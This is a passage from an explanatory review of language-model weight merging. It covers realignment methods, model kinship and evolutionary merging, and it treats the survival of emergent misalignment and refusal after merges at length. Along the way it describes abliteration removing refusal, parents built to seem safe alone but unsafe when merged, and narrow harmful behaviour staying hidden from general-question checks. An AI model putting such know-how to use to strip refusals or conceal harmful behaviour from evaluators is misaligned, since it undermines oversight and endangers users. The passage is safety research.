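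A low barrier doesn't show that a particular behaviour has survived. The loss is averaged over a large amount of text, and harmful requests may be rare or absent in it, so a merged model could have a low loss and still lose much of a parent's refusal training.

Sharing a base does not guarantee that two models can be merged, because they can drift apart. DARE failed after long further pre-training had caused such drift. Sakana AI cites this result in its work on evolutionary merging, and adds that there is no standard measure of whether two models are compatible.

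### Realigning models from separate training runs

Song and Zheng recount that in 2018 Garipov and colleagues found that a curve of low loss can connect separately trained networks, even when the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues described the straight-line version, in which the loss stays low along the line itself. Entezari and colleagues then conjectured that most of the barrier comes from permutation symmetry, so reordering the units of one network would remove it.

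*Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth and colleagues, turned the conjecture into a practical method. Its best-known procedure, weight matching, searches for the order of one network's units that brings its weights as close as possible to the other's, then interpolates between the two networks. In the example above, this means swapping parent B's units back. The method worked for several kinds of image network, but some of them needed wide enough layers. Jordan and colleagues found that averaging even well-aligned networks produced internal signals with the wrong statistics, and that correcting those signals lowered the barrier further.

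Language models are harder to realign because most of them are transformers, which have more symmetries than reordering. A transformer's layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers for each word. Rotating that list, like the axes of a graph, and adjusting every layer's weights to match leaves the model's answers unchanged. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, work with a broad family of these transformations. They start from weight matching, then adjust the rotations step by step to reduce the loss along the line between the two models. They transform both models, rather than fitting one to the other as earlier methods did.

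They report a barrier close to zero for language models with 160 million weights, and small barriers for models with billions of weights. A large image model, ViT-L, kept more than 69% accuracy on ImageNet along the whole line. These are the strongest results so far for separately trained transformers. But the language results measure how well the merged model predicts ordinary text, and a low loss doesn't show that it has gained a skill only one parent had. The adjustment also needs data and repeated optimisation, unlike an ordinary merge.

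Ito and colleagues look for an order of units that minimises interference between the two networks, rather than one that makes them as similar as possible. Suppose a network has four hidden units, and parent A uses only the first two while parent B uses only the last two. Adding the parents' weights gives a child that runs both computations side by side and outputs the sum of their answers. The method adds the weights because averaging would halve both the incoming and the outgoing weights, shrinking the sum to a quarter. It merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, which weight matching struggles to do. The networks were small, and the method needs enough spare width for both computations.

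*Git Re-Basin* also inspired *A correlation-permutation approach for speech-music encoders model merging* (2025), which applies the same kind of reordering to audio transformers with different training objectives and data, and reports that merging them is feasible.

A search can sometimes appear to get past the barrier without any realignment. In *MeGA*, Yun (2024) trained pairs of image networks from different random starts and used a genetic algorithm to search for good blends of their weights. For one pair, with accuracies of 0.809 and 0.793, the plain average failed and the best blend reached 0.822. The plain average's printed accuracy of 0.010 is probably an error, because guessing among ten classes gives about 0.1. The best candidate in the first generation already scored 0.804, close to the better parent. If each candidate used one blending ratio, twenty random candidates would usually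 include one that was at least 95% one parent, so the search may have improved a near-copy of one network rather than combined two.

### The barrier in biology

Bacteria have a similar matching problem. A loose fragment of DNA that enters a cell usually can't copy itself, so the cell's descendants lose it unless it becomes part of the chromosome. This happens mainly through homologous recombination, in which enzymes line the fragment up with a matching stretch of the chromosome and exchange the two. The enzymes need a short run of nearly identical DNA to begin, and a repair system that detects mismatches often stops the exchange. The rate of recombination therefore falls roughly exponentially as the DNA of two lineages diverges.

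A plasmid doesn't need to match any part of the chromosome, because it has its own starting point for copying. It can persist beside the chromosome as long as the cell's machinery recognises that starting point. Some plasmids can persist in a wide range of distantly related species.

Weight merging resembles homologous recombination. Both replace or modify material at corresponding positions, and both work less well as the two sources diverge. Recombination enzymes search for the matching stretch of DNA, while ordinary merging combines weights at the same position without checking that they correspond. Realignment methods add this search. A DNA fragment that doesn't match leaves the bacterium unchanged, but merging software will average two unrelated models of the same shape and produce a useless child model.

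The comparison between adapters and plasmids is limited because plasmids can move between much more distantly related hosts than adapters can. On an unrelated model of the same shape, an adapter would change weights that have different functions.

### Models with different architectures

Several recent methods combine models with different architectures, although most do more than merge weights. FuseChat, for example, begins with distillation. *Transport and Merge* (2026) stays closer to weight merging. It compares how the two models' units respond to a small set of inputs, uses a mathematical matching technique, optimal transport, to work out which units correspond, and fuses the weights accordingly. Light training can follow. The paper reports consistent improvements for target models in languages with little training data and in specialist subjects. It also warns that the target may pick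 up biases, factual errors or unsafe behaviours from the source model.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, report a more radical merge, between models with different architectures. Their software scores possible pairs of weight matrices by role, dimensions and shape, and combines the pairs that are compatible enough. They used it to join the attention parts of a transformer to components from Mamba, an architecture that processes text differently, and say the result beat both parents on selected reasoning tests without retraining. The researchers work for the company that makes the models, and they present this merge only as supporting evidence. Their main results come from parents with a shared base.

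*NinaXander* (2026) joins models from different architecture families without merging any weights, by connecting frozen blocks of two models and converting the signals that pass between them. Of all these methods, it is the most like a plasmid in that each part keeps its own weights and needs only a working connection to its host.

### Model kinship

Some pairs of models with the same base are more closely related than others. Hu and colleagues (2024, published 2025) propose a measure of this called model kinship, which is the similarity between two models' task vectors. For a merge of more than two models, it is the average over all pairs. They calculate similarity as the Pearson correlation coefficient, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, or the distance between them. The first two are 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones.

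In the four-weight example from the first section, the mathematics parent and the chat parent are almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.19. Their equal average has a cosine of 0.72 with the mathematics parent and 0.55 with the chat parent. Each merge therefore creates a close relative of both parents, and the next merge may combine that model with another relative.

Hu and colleagues compare kinship with merge gain, which is the child's average benchmark score minus the mean of its parents' scores. When they merged a mathematics model (63.72) with a chat model (66.28), the child scored 66.84, a gain of 1.84 over the parents' mean of 65.00 but only 0.56 above the better parent. Because gain is measured against the mean, a merge can have a positive gain and still score lower than its better parent.

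For the comparison, they collected merged models based on Mistral-7B from Hugging Face, with scores on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They chose merges with exactly two parents, spread evenly over average scores from 70 to 76.86, the highest for a merged model of that size. Their list has 37 entries, one of which seems to be a repeat with a misspelt name. More than half belong to two long chains of merges that lead to the same model, so the entries are not independent.

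The Pearson correlation between kinship and gain was −0.50 (p = 0.063). The correlation between kinship and the absolute size of the gain was −0.59 (p = 0.023). Distantly related parents therefore tended to produce larger changes, but kinship predicted the size of a change better than its direction. Part of this is unavoidable, because two nearly identical parents produce a nearly identical child, whose score can hardly differ from theirs.

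The evidence is also weaker than the list of 37 merges suggests, because the published correlations appear to come only from the 14 merges in the longer chain. Those 14 give a correlation of −0.51 with a p-value of about 0.06, whereas a correlation of −0.50 over all 37 would have a p-value of about 0.002, not the reported 0.063. Some individual merges also don't fit the pattern. In Hu and colleagues' own experiment, a pair with a kinship of 0.93 gained 2.16 points, while two pairs with a kinship of about 0.57 lost almost 4.

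Hu and colleagues studied repeated merging by following the two longest branches in the ancestry of YamshadowExperiment28-7B. They reconstructed this ancestry from developers' descriptions of each model. The longer branch is the chain of 14 merges from the previous section. The table shows their figures averaged over parts of each branch.

| Part of the chain | Mean kinship of the parents | Mean gain | Score of the last child |
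|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chain, merges 1 to 8 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 76.29 |
| Longer chain, merges 9 to 14 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 76.86 |
| Shorter chain, merge 1 | 0.02 | 2.89 | 72.25 |
| Shorter chain, merges 2 to 9 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 76.50 |
| Shorter chain, merges 10 to 12 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 76.86 |

In both chains the parents became more alike and the gains shrank almost to nothing. The only merge of nearly unrelated parents had by far the largest gain. However, the last three merges are the same in both chains, so the table contains fewer than two independent cases. Hu and colleagues also started from one of the best models on the leaderboard and worked backwards, so chains that ended badly could not appear.

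Hu and colleagues suggest that developers stop merging when the best models in a pool have a kinship above 0.9, which they estimate would save about 30% of the time with little loss of performance. Merging the best model with a less similar one helped in their main experiment and in a separate test that included programming, raising the best average score in the latter from 47.34 to 48.47. The improvement was smaller with models based on Llama 2, from 53.2 to 53.4.

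### Letting a search choose the parents

Hu and colleagues' procedure is a simple form of evolutionary merging, in which a program chooses the parents by benchmark score. Sakana AI's M2N2 (2025), a more elaborate version, keeps an archive of models and repeatedly picks two of them, along with a mixing ratio and a point at which to split their weights. The child takes more from one parent before that point and more from the other after it. If the child outscores the worst model in the archive, it replaces that model.

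The score rewards models for solving questions that others can't. Each question has a fixed number of points, split equally among the models that answer it correctly. After choosing the first parent by this score, the program favours a second parent that does well where the first does badly. Both rules keep the archive varied, which addresses the same problem as kinship without comparing weights.

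Sakana AI tested M2N2 on a mathematics model and a model trained to act in online environments, both based on Llama 2 7B. The mathematics model scored 74.22 on GSM8K and 0 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, while the other model scored 6.29 and 88.88. After 1,000 evaluations, the merged child model scored 40.16 and 86.81. Its average of 63.49 was higher than either parent's and well above the 49.06 of an earlier search method. It kept nearly all of the shopping skill but only about 54% of the mathematics score, so Sakana AI's summary overstates the result when it describes the child as excelling at both.

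MERGEvolve, a later method (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Model Merging to Evolution*), uses merging only as a starting point. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-2b-it on ten subjects to make ten specialists. MERGEvolve merges these, giving more weight to those that score better on the target task. It then makes ten copies of the result, adds random noise to each, and moves the merged model's weights towards the copies that score best on 200 validation questions. After ten rounds, the model scored highest of the methods compared on nine of twelve tests. In programming it scored 42.72, compared with 31.78 for the best specialist.

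Variety among the parents helped here too. Starting from ten different specialists gave results 13.58% better on average than starting from ten copies of the best one. Wang and colleagues also report that the final model solved some questions that every specialist had got wrong, including 13.95% of such questions in ARC, a science test. But most ARC questions offer four choices, so guessing would get about 25% of them right, and this figure is not evidence of a new ability.

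Other recent methods follow the same pattern. In *EvoGM* (2026), the best merged models of each round become the parents of the next, and a trained generator proposes the mixing weights in place of random changes. Kim and colleagues describe each candidate merge by 14 numbers, which they call its genome. Their main model, with 27 billion weights, scored 86.9% on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, compared with 86.2% for the better parent, a gain of one or two questions. These searches require many test runs of large models. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the computation required is probably why models made by evolutionary search are absent from public leaderboards.

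All of these programs select for benchmark scores. M2N2 selected for mathematics and web shopping, and MERGEvolve for whichever tasks the researchers chose, from translation to recognising emotions in dialogue. Neither Sakana AI nor Wang and colleagues report testing refusal. Selection could still affect it indirectly. A candidate so cautious that it declined some legitimate benchmark questions would score lower and be discarded, so the search may favour less cautious models without anyone intending this.

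An ability that the program doesn't measure can also survive merging. When Sakana AI used M2N2 to merge image generators, the program scored candidates only on Japanese prompts, yet the final model also handled English prompts well. Refusal of harmful requests may be less likely to survive, because a merge may include only one parent that refuses them, whereas three of the four starting image generators had been trained mainly on English prompts.

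## What happens to a behaviour held by one parent, both or neither

When a developer averages two models, a weight change present in only one parent is halved in the child, while a change present in both is kept in full. Behaviour does not necessarily scale with the weights, because a model can stop showing a behaviour while keeping half of the weight change that produced it. Two experiments from 2026 measured this for safety-relevant behaviours. Nineteenth-century biologists debated a similar question, whether crossing two organisms dilutes their traits.

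### Blending and particulate inheritance

Under blending inheritance, a child's trait is the average of its parents' traits. A red-flowered plant crossed with a white-flowered one would have pink offspring, and each further cross with a white plant would make the pink paler. Darwin and many of his contemporaries thought heredity worked roughly like this. Under particulate inheritance, parents pass on discrete units that stay intact. Gregor Mendel's pea experiments supported this second view. When he crossed purple-flowered plants with white-flowered ones, all the offspring had purple flowers, but about a quarter of the next generation had flowers as white as their grandparent's.

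In *The Origin of Species*, an 1867 review of Darwin's book, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin worked out how dilution would affect a rare variant. He imagined a species in which a million animals are born and ten thousand survive to breed, and gave one animal twice the usual chance of survival, which is still only one in fifty. If it survives, it must mate with an ordinary partner, so its young have half of its advantage, its grandchildren a quarter and its great-grandchildren an eighth. After a few generations the advantage is too small to matter, an effect later writers called swamping.

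Jenkin also considered the opposite case, in which every descendant keeps the trait in full, no matter how little of its ancestry comes from the original animal. The trait would spread to the whole species. He thought this contradicted ordinary experience, but it is closer to how genes work. A gene variant may not reach every descendant, but any descendant that inherits it gets all of it.

Jenkin's numbers contained a mistake. He gave each survivor a hundred young, of which one would survive on average, but each young animal has two parents, so this replaces only half of the population. *Jenkin Off* (2009), a post on the economics blog The Big Questions, points out that all life would die out under this model, and that the mathematician Arthur Sladen Davis corrected the error in *Nature* in 1871. If each pair has two hundred young instead, the favoured animal's descendants roughly double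 in number each generation while their advantage halves, so the trait spreads thinly through the population and doesn't vanish. Merging likewise dilutes a behaviour only in one line of descent, because the original parent's file remains available on the Hub for other merges.

### How fast a parent's share shrinks

Averaging weights is blending in the strict sense. Suppose a developer averages model A equally with an unrelated model, averages the child with another unrelated model, and continues in this way, always with the same base. If τ stands for A's task vector and τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ for those of the partners, the child's task vector is

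after one merge: ½τ + ½τ₁
after two merges: ¼τ + ¼τ₁ + ½τ₂
after three merges: ⅛τ + ⅛τ₁ + ¼τ₂ + ½τ₃

After n equal merges, A's task vector has a share of (½)ⁿ, which is 12.5% after three merges, about 3% after five and about 0.1% after ten. After 14 merges, the length of the longest chain Hu and colleagues traced, the first parent would have a share of 1/16,384 and the latest partner would have half. A's share falls more slowly if each new partner gets a mixing weight λ below ½. It is then (1 − λ)ⁿ, so ten merges at λ = 0.1 leave 35%.

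The formula applies only to changes that the partners lack. Suppose each parent's task vector is the sum of a part s that all the parents share and a part u of its own. The average of s + u₁ and s + u₂ is s + ½u₁ + ½u₂, so s stays at full strength however many such merges follow. In the four-weight example from the first section, both parents had changed the fourth weight by +0.2, so their average also changed it by +0.2.

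Blending also makes a population more uniform. According to teaching material from the University of Utah, blending inheritance halves the variance in each generation. This happens because the average of two independent values has half the variance of a single value. If people kept averaging random pairs from a pool of models, the models would soon be nearly identical, which fits the rising kinship that Hu and colleagues saw along their chains. Mendelian inheritance alone doesn't reduce variation like this.

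Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared the internal signals of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. When they averaged two such models' weights, the merged model's signals at each layer were often close to the average of the parents' signals. The merged model's words need not be a similar blend, because a model that favours one word over another will usually still choose it after a weak push towards the other. Half of a parent's change may therefore be enough to keep a behaviour almost intact, or too little to produce it at all.

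### Emergent misalignment as a test case

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) tested how merging affects emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour on unrelated questions that appears after a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of harmful examples. A model trained to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers when someone asks what it would do as ruler of the world. One training run therefore gives the model a narrow behaviour that the developer trained directly and a broad one that emerged as a side effect.

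Researchers disagree about how reliably this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in very large ones. Stopping training early usually avoided it and kept over 90% of the performance on the trained task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that part of it may come from the data and the evaluation method. Zhou and Rodolà used existing adapters, which other researchers had built to show the effect in smaller models, so their results concern a behaviour that a model already has and do not measure how often fine-tuning creates it.

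They used four of these adapters, two for each of the chat models Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, one adapter was trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. They measured broad misalignment with eight general questions, such as what the model would wish for or what to do when bored. They measured the narrow behaviour with versions of the same questions set in a hospital or a bank. They had to write the financial versions themselves, so they treat the medical results as the main evidence.

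Another language model scored each answer for alignment and coherence, and the misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that scored below a fixed alignment threshold. Its ratings largely agreed with those of a second model from a different developer (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). One person rated 62 answers and agreed with the first model on 90% of them.

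Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, caution that such rates are sensitive to the few questions used, the judge and the thresholds, and can reflect lost ability rather than misalignment. Counting only coherent answers guards against part of this problem, and moving the thresholds did not reverse any of Zhou and Rodolà's comparisons. However, when Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A merged model could therefore keep a parent's overall rate while the kind of misbehaviour changes.

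Their basic merge is a weighted average of two adapters:

merged change = (1 − λ) · misaligned adapter + λ · partner adapter

Here λ is the partner's share. A partner with much larger weight changes will dominate the sum even at a small share, so the same λ can have very different effects with different partners. Zhou and Rodolà therefore matched the norms of the two sets of weight changes. The norm is the length of a set of changes, or the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the misaligned adapter's changes to some part of the network had a norm of 2 and the partner's had a norm of 1, they doubled the partner's changes there before merging.

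They report the results as retention, the strength of a behaviour in the merged model divided by its strength in the parent that had it. If a parent gives misaligned answers 30% of the time and the child 12%, retention is 40%. For behaviours that the base model already shows to some degree, they first subtract the base model's score from both numbers. When both parents have the behaviour, they compare the merged model with a weighted average of the parents' rates. If the parents' rates are 30% and 20%, an equal merge that scores 25% has a retention of 100%.

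### When the partner shares the behaviour and when it doesn't

The medical and financial adapters had different narrow training but the same broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà merged the two and, for comparison, merged a misaligned adapter with a benign one from an unrelated task. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after each merge.

| Base model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
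|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

With a misaligned partner, retention stayed between 83% and 96% at every mixing weight. In an equal merge with a benign partner, it was 1% on Qwen. For Llama, the paper reports 0% in its text and 1% in its table.

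In the benign merges, broad misalignment falls faster than the misaligned adapter's share of the mix. At λ = 0.4 the adapter makes up 60% of the mix, but only 10% of its broad misalignment remains on Qwen and 5% on Llama. The (½)ⁿ rule would therefore greatly overstate how long this behaviour lasts, since a single equal merge with a benign partner almost eliminates it. The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern, because in a separate comparison of merging methods, Zhou and Rodolà's plain average for Qwen retained 36% at λ = 0.25, compared with 51% in the main experiment.

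One possible reason that two unrelated trainings reinforce each other in a merge is that both draw on something the base model already contains. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined several misaligned fine-tunes and ranked their attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier words, by how much they contributed to the misaligned answers. Three of the top five heads were the same in every fine-tune. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a set of directions in the model's internal signals that exists before any harmful training. Adding these directions to the signals of a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misaligned more often than the fine-tuned model was.

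If both parents push the internal signals in the same direction, their average should push them about as far, provided that Zhou and colleagues' finding about averaged signals holds here. With a benign partner, the push would be about half as strong. The parents' weight changes would not have to be similar. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a broad misalignment rate of 26.6% after training that kept certain weights from changing along the shared directions, against 26.7% without the restriction. Zhou and Rodolà don't report how similar the medical and financial adapters are, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Removing the shared directions from a finished model's signals eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so other parts of the network must contribute.

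### The narrow harm lasts longer

Merging with a benign partner also weakened the narrow harmful behaviour, but more slowly than it weakened broad misalignment. At λ = 0.4, the medical adapter on Qwen retained 37% of the narrow behaviour and 10% of the broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two at seven mixing weights for each of the four adapters. The narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Most of the other six were at λ = 0.1, where merging had changed little, or at high values, where both behaviours were nearly gone.

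They then repeated the test on Llama, with a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter as partners. This brought the total to 44 significant differences in 56 comparisons, again with no reversals. An adapter of random numbers gave the same ordering, though the gap was sometimes tiny. At λ = 0.25, the financial adapter on Qwen kept 87% of its broad misalignment and 88% of its narrow behaviour, while the medical adapter kept 38% and 67%.

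Norm matching could have produced the effect artificially, so Zhou and Rodolà also merged some adapters at their natural size. The mathematics adapter gave the same result. The retrieval adapter, which strongly steers the model towards aligned answers, removed both behaviours at a mixing weight of only 0.1. In ordinary use, where nobody matches norms, the outcome can depend as much on the partner's size and training as on its share of the mix.

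The merging method also affects how much of a behaviour survives. At λ = 0.1 on Qwen, the merged model kept 85% of the broad misalignment with a plain average, 86% with DARE and 48% with TIES. A merge that only trimmed small changes kept 76%, so trimming alone does not explain the low figure under TIES. TIES also removed more of the narrow behaviour. Developers often choose TIES to preserve the parent models' skills, but in these tests it preserved less of a parent's behaviour than averaging did.

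Zhou and Rodolà argue that broad misalignment is lost faster because the narrow behaviour relies on many weight changes that can substitute for one another. To test this, they kept random subsets of an adapter's weight changes and set the rest to zero, without merging in a partner. When they kept 60% of the entries, retention of the narrow behaviour was roughly 30% on Qwen and 20% on Llama, while retention of the broad behaviour never exceeded about 10%. The narrow behaviour was retained better in all 30 comparisons.

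A simpler explanation that also fits is that broad misalignment needs a stronger effect from the adapter than the narrow behaviour does, and both experiments may show only this. Keeping a random 60% of the adapter's entries cuts its expected effect to 60%, unless the remaining entries are enlarged, as in DARE. Averaging at λ = 0.4 cuts it by the same amount and gave similar results, leaving 37% of the narrow behaviour and 10% of the broad one on Qwen. Zhou and Rodolà also tried scaling down an adapter, which produced the same ordering.

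How much of a behaviour survives depends on which changes remain. The medical adapter on Qwen retained 74% of its broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow behaviour with the largest 25% of the changes, but retained neither with a random 25%.

This ordering could mislead a developer who merges a suspect adapter into a benign mixture and then asks the merged model general questions. The answers may look normal while the model still gives dangerous medical advice. The risk is greatest when the suspect adapter makes up more than half of the mix, because every method in the comparison removed nearly all of both behaviours at an equal mix. A developer who knew the subject of the harmful training could test for it directly, but people who merge models often don't know how the parents were trained.

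All of these merges combined adapters, which leave some parts of a model unchanged, including the embeddings and the output layer. Merging complete models averages those parts too, but Zhou and Rodolà did not test this.

### An ability that neither parent has

Joint training on two tasks can give a model an ability that training on either task alone barely produces. Zhou and Rodolà tested whether merging two single-task models can do the same. They used activation oracles, which are adapters that let a language model read another model's internal signals and answer questions about them in words. One parent had learned to answer yes-or-no questions about the signals, and the other to answer questions about the instructions given to the model being read. A third oracle had trained on both tasks.

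The oracles had to name a secret word using only signals from models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal it. None of the oracles had been trained on this task. The jointly trained oracle succeeded in 23.7% of cases, while neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Zhou and Rodolà merged the parents in many ways, including weighted sums, task arithmetic and TIES, and the merged oracles succeeded in 6.2% to 12.6% of cases. The best merge had 53% of the joint oracle's accuracy on this task, but 84% of its accuracy on the yes-or-no task after a correction for guessing.

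Geometry helps to explain the shortfall. However large the model, all weighted sums of two task vectors lie on one plane, so no choice of mixing weights can reach a joint oracle that lies off it. Zhou and Rodolà calculated that the closest weighted sum accounted for 37% of the joint oracle's squared norm on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. Allowing different mixing weights in each part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. The parents' changes were almost unrelated, with cosines of 0.08 and 0.04, so cancellation does not explain the shortfall.

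On its own, the part of the joint oracle that lay off the plane named none of the secret words. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added it to the closest weighted sum, accuracy rose almost in a straight line from 9.7% to 23.7%. This shows that the joint oracle needs that part, but some other set of weights might produce the same ability without it. TIES can also leave the plane, because it treats each weight separately, but it did no better. The accuracy figures for merged oracles come from one model family and concern one ability, so they don't establish a general rule.

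Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model combines two skills that its parents already had. Song and Zheng warn that merged models may also show unsafe behaviours that none of their parents had, though they cite no experiment for this. They add that people can deliberately build parents that seem safe on their own but are unsafe when merged.

### Refusal merged with harm grading

In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, a behaviour held by only one parent nearly vanished in an equal merge. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found a case in which such a behaviour survived. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a Google chat model with about one billion weights, to grade how harmful a medical request is on a scale from 0 to 3. They fine-tuned another copy to refuse harmful requests worded to get past a model's defences. They then merged the two copies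 in equal proportions by four methods.

The researchers suspected that the refusal model dominated the merges because it had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the grading model. They therefore trained another refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The table shows the percentage of requests each model graded correctly and the percentage of harmful requests it refused.

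| Model | Grading, original run | Refusal, original run | Grading, matched run | Refusal, matched run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 28.7 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

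In the original run, the merged models refused 81% to 85% of harmful requests, while grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 12.9%. If behaviour had blended evenly, they would have refused about 44% of harmful requests and graded about 39% correctly. By Zhou and Rodolà's measure, which subtracts the base model's score, the linear average retained 88% of the refusal parent's behaviour and 16% of the grading parent's.

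The grading scores are well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades. A model that graded badly should score closer to chance, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade at all. The base model's score of 0.3% supports this explanation. The merged models may still have contained some of the grading parent's knowledge but refused, or answered in another form, when asked to grade.

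The refusal parent also answered fewer harmless requests than the base model, 73.8% compared with 92.9%. The linear average answered 81.0%, and it had lost most of the ability to tell degrees of harm apart.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the updates. In every layer, the refusal model's changes from the base had a norm four to five times that of the grading model's. The two sets of changes were almost unrelated (cosine 0.011), so they did not generally cancel. Size plausibly explains the result for TIES, which favours large changes and kept the refusal model's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

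Size alone doesn't explain the result of linear averaging, which halves both updates whatever their size. The matched run, which used a smaller refusal update, is also evidence against an indirect effect of size. Half of the original refusal update is about twice as long as the whole grading update. If it moved the model so far that the grading changes no longer worked, grading should have recovered in the matched run. Grading accuracy instead fell slightly under linear averaging, from 12.7% to 10.5%, and stayed low under SLERP and TIES.

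DARE with TIES was the exception, with 20.0% accuracy in the matched run. That is still below chance, and the merged model's refusal rate of 29.2% was about the same as the base model's, so the merge had mostly lost both behaviours. Choudhary and colleagues nevertheless see the accuracy result as support for their explanation, because the smaller refusal update no longer dominated.

The matched run also has two weaknesses as a test. The new refusal parent was weaker at refusing before any merging, so Choudhary and colleagues could not separate the effect of its update size from the effect of its weaker behaviour. They report that the share of its weight changes larger than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, but not how the overall norm of those changes compares with the grading model's. They propose merging the original models with matched norms as the next step.

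The two behaviours may differ in how much of their update they need, which would explain both runs better. Refusal after long training may work even at half strength, while grading needs precise changes that stop working when a merge halves them. The refusal results support this, since retention in the linear average was 88% after training on 262,000 examples but only 62% after training on 9,000. If this explanation is right, whether a parent's refusal survives depends partly on how thoroughly its developer trained it, but no one has yet tested this directly.

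Choudhary and colleagues also looked for damage in the attention heads by searching for the smallest set of heads that each model needed for its task. The merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that grading had needed, but they could not grade. Shared heads in a parent and a child therefore don't show that the child has inherited the behaviour, and the same caution applies to the heads that misaligned models share.

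This experiment covers one small model and one pair of behaviours, and every merge used equal weights. Choudhary and colleagues did not test general reasoning or knowledge, so their results don't show whether the merged models that kept refusing were still useful for other work.

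## Whether refusal survives merging with a capability-focused model

In the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, one parent model was trained specifically to refuse harmful requests. Developers more often merge an ordinary chat model, which learned to refuse as one part of its training, with a capability-focused model fine-tuned for mathematics, code or medicine. They want the new skill and usually assume the refusals will survive.

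### "One bad model spoils the bunch"

The first prominent evidence against that assumption came in 2024 from Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. They tested several popular merging methods and found that merged models took on their parents' unsafe behaviour along with their expertise. Llama Guard, a classifier made by Meta, classified the models' answers to fixed prompts as safe or unsafe. The paper proposed generating artificial safety examples and using them to set up the merge, so that refusal is treated as one more skill to preserve.

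A single classifier gives only a rough measure of how often a model gives harmful answers. Ma and colleagues used a later version, Llama Guard 3, as one of their two judges. It flagged 10 to 40 percentage points more answers as harmful than their combined rule did, and it agreed with human judgement less often than the other judge. Harmfulness rates based on Llama Guard alone may therefore be too high, although this affects comparisons between models less than it affects each model's rate.

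Later papers describe the 2024 finding in two ways. Choudhary and colleagues say that a misaligned model can compromise the aligned models it is merged with, while Ma and colleagues say that skill models degrade an aligned one. The wording matters because a parent can lack refusals for different reasons:

- Its developer fine-tuned a chat model on other material, which weakened the refusals as a side effect.
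- Its developer fine-tuned a pretrained base model, which had never learned to refuse.
- Someone removed the refusals on purpose and published the result as an "uncensored" model.

Researchers have since used merging to repair refusal as well. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) interpolates between the weight changes from specialist training and those from safety training, and reports safer medical and financial models with little or no loss of expertise. Merging therefore doesn't always damage refusal, and it would be useful to know which parents and proportions do.

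### SkillSafe-Bench

Ma and colleagues varied both systematically in SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark published in August 2026. They took the three chat models described in the first section (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct) and merged each separately with two donors, using four methods and five mixing weights. They then tested the 120 merged models on the same 400 harmful requests.

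The researchers made the mathematics donor by training a LoRA adapter for the chat model on a public set of mathematics problems and adding the adapter to the model's weights. The other donor was a public uncensored version of the same chat model, produced by abliteration. Abliteration finds a direction in a model's internal signals that accompanies refusal, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer use it.

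Both donors descend directly from the chat model, so every merge has the form

child = chat model + λ · f(donor − chat model).

At λ = 0 the child is the chat model, and at λ = 1 under task arithmetic it is the donor. The merges in between lie on the line from a model to its own descendant, so they don't join two separate lineages. They are close to the last of the five hard cases in the second section, where a fine-tuned model is averaged into its own base. They measure how much of a donor's change a chat model can take on before it stops refusing.

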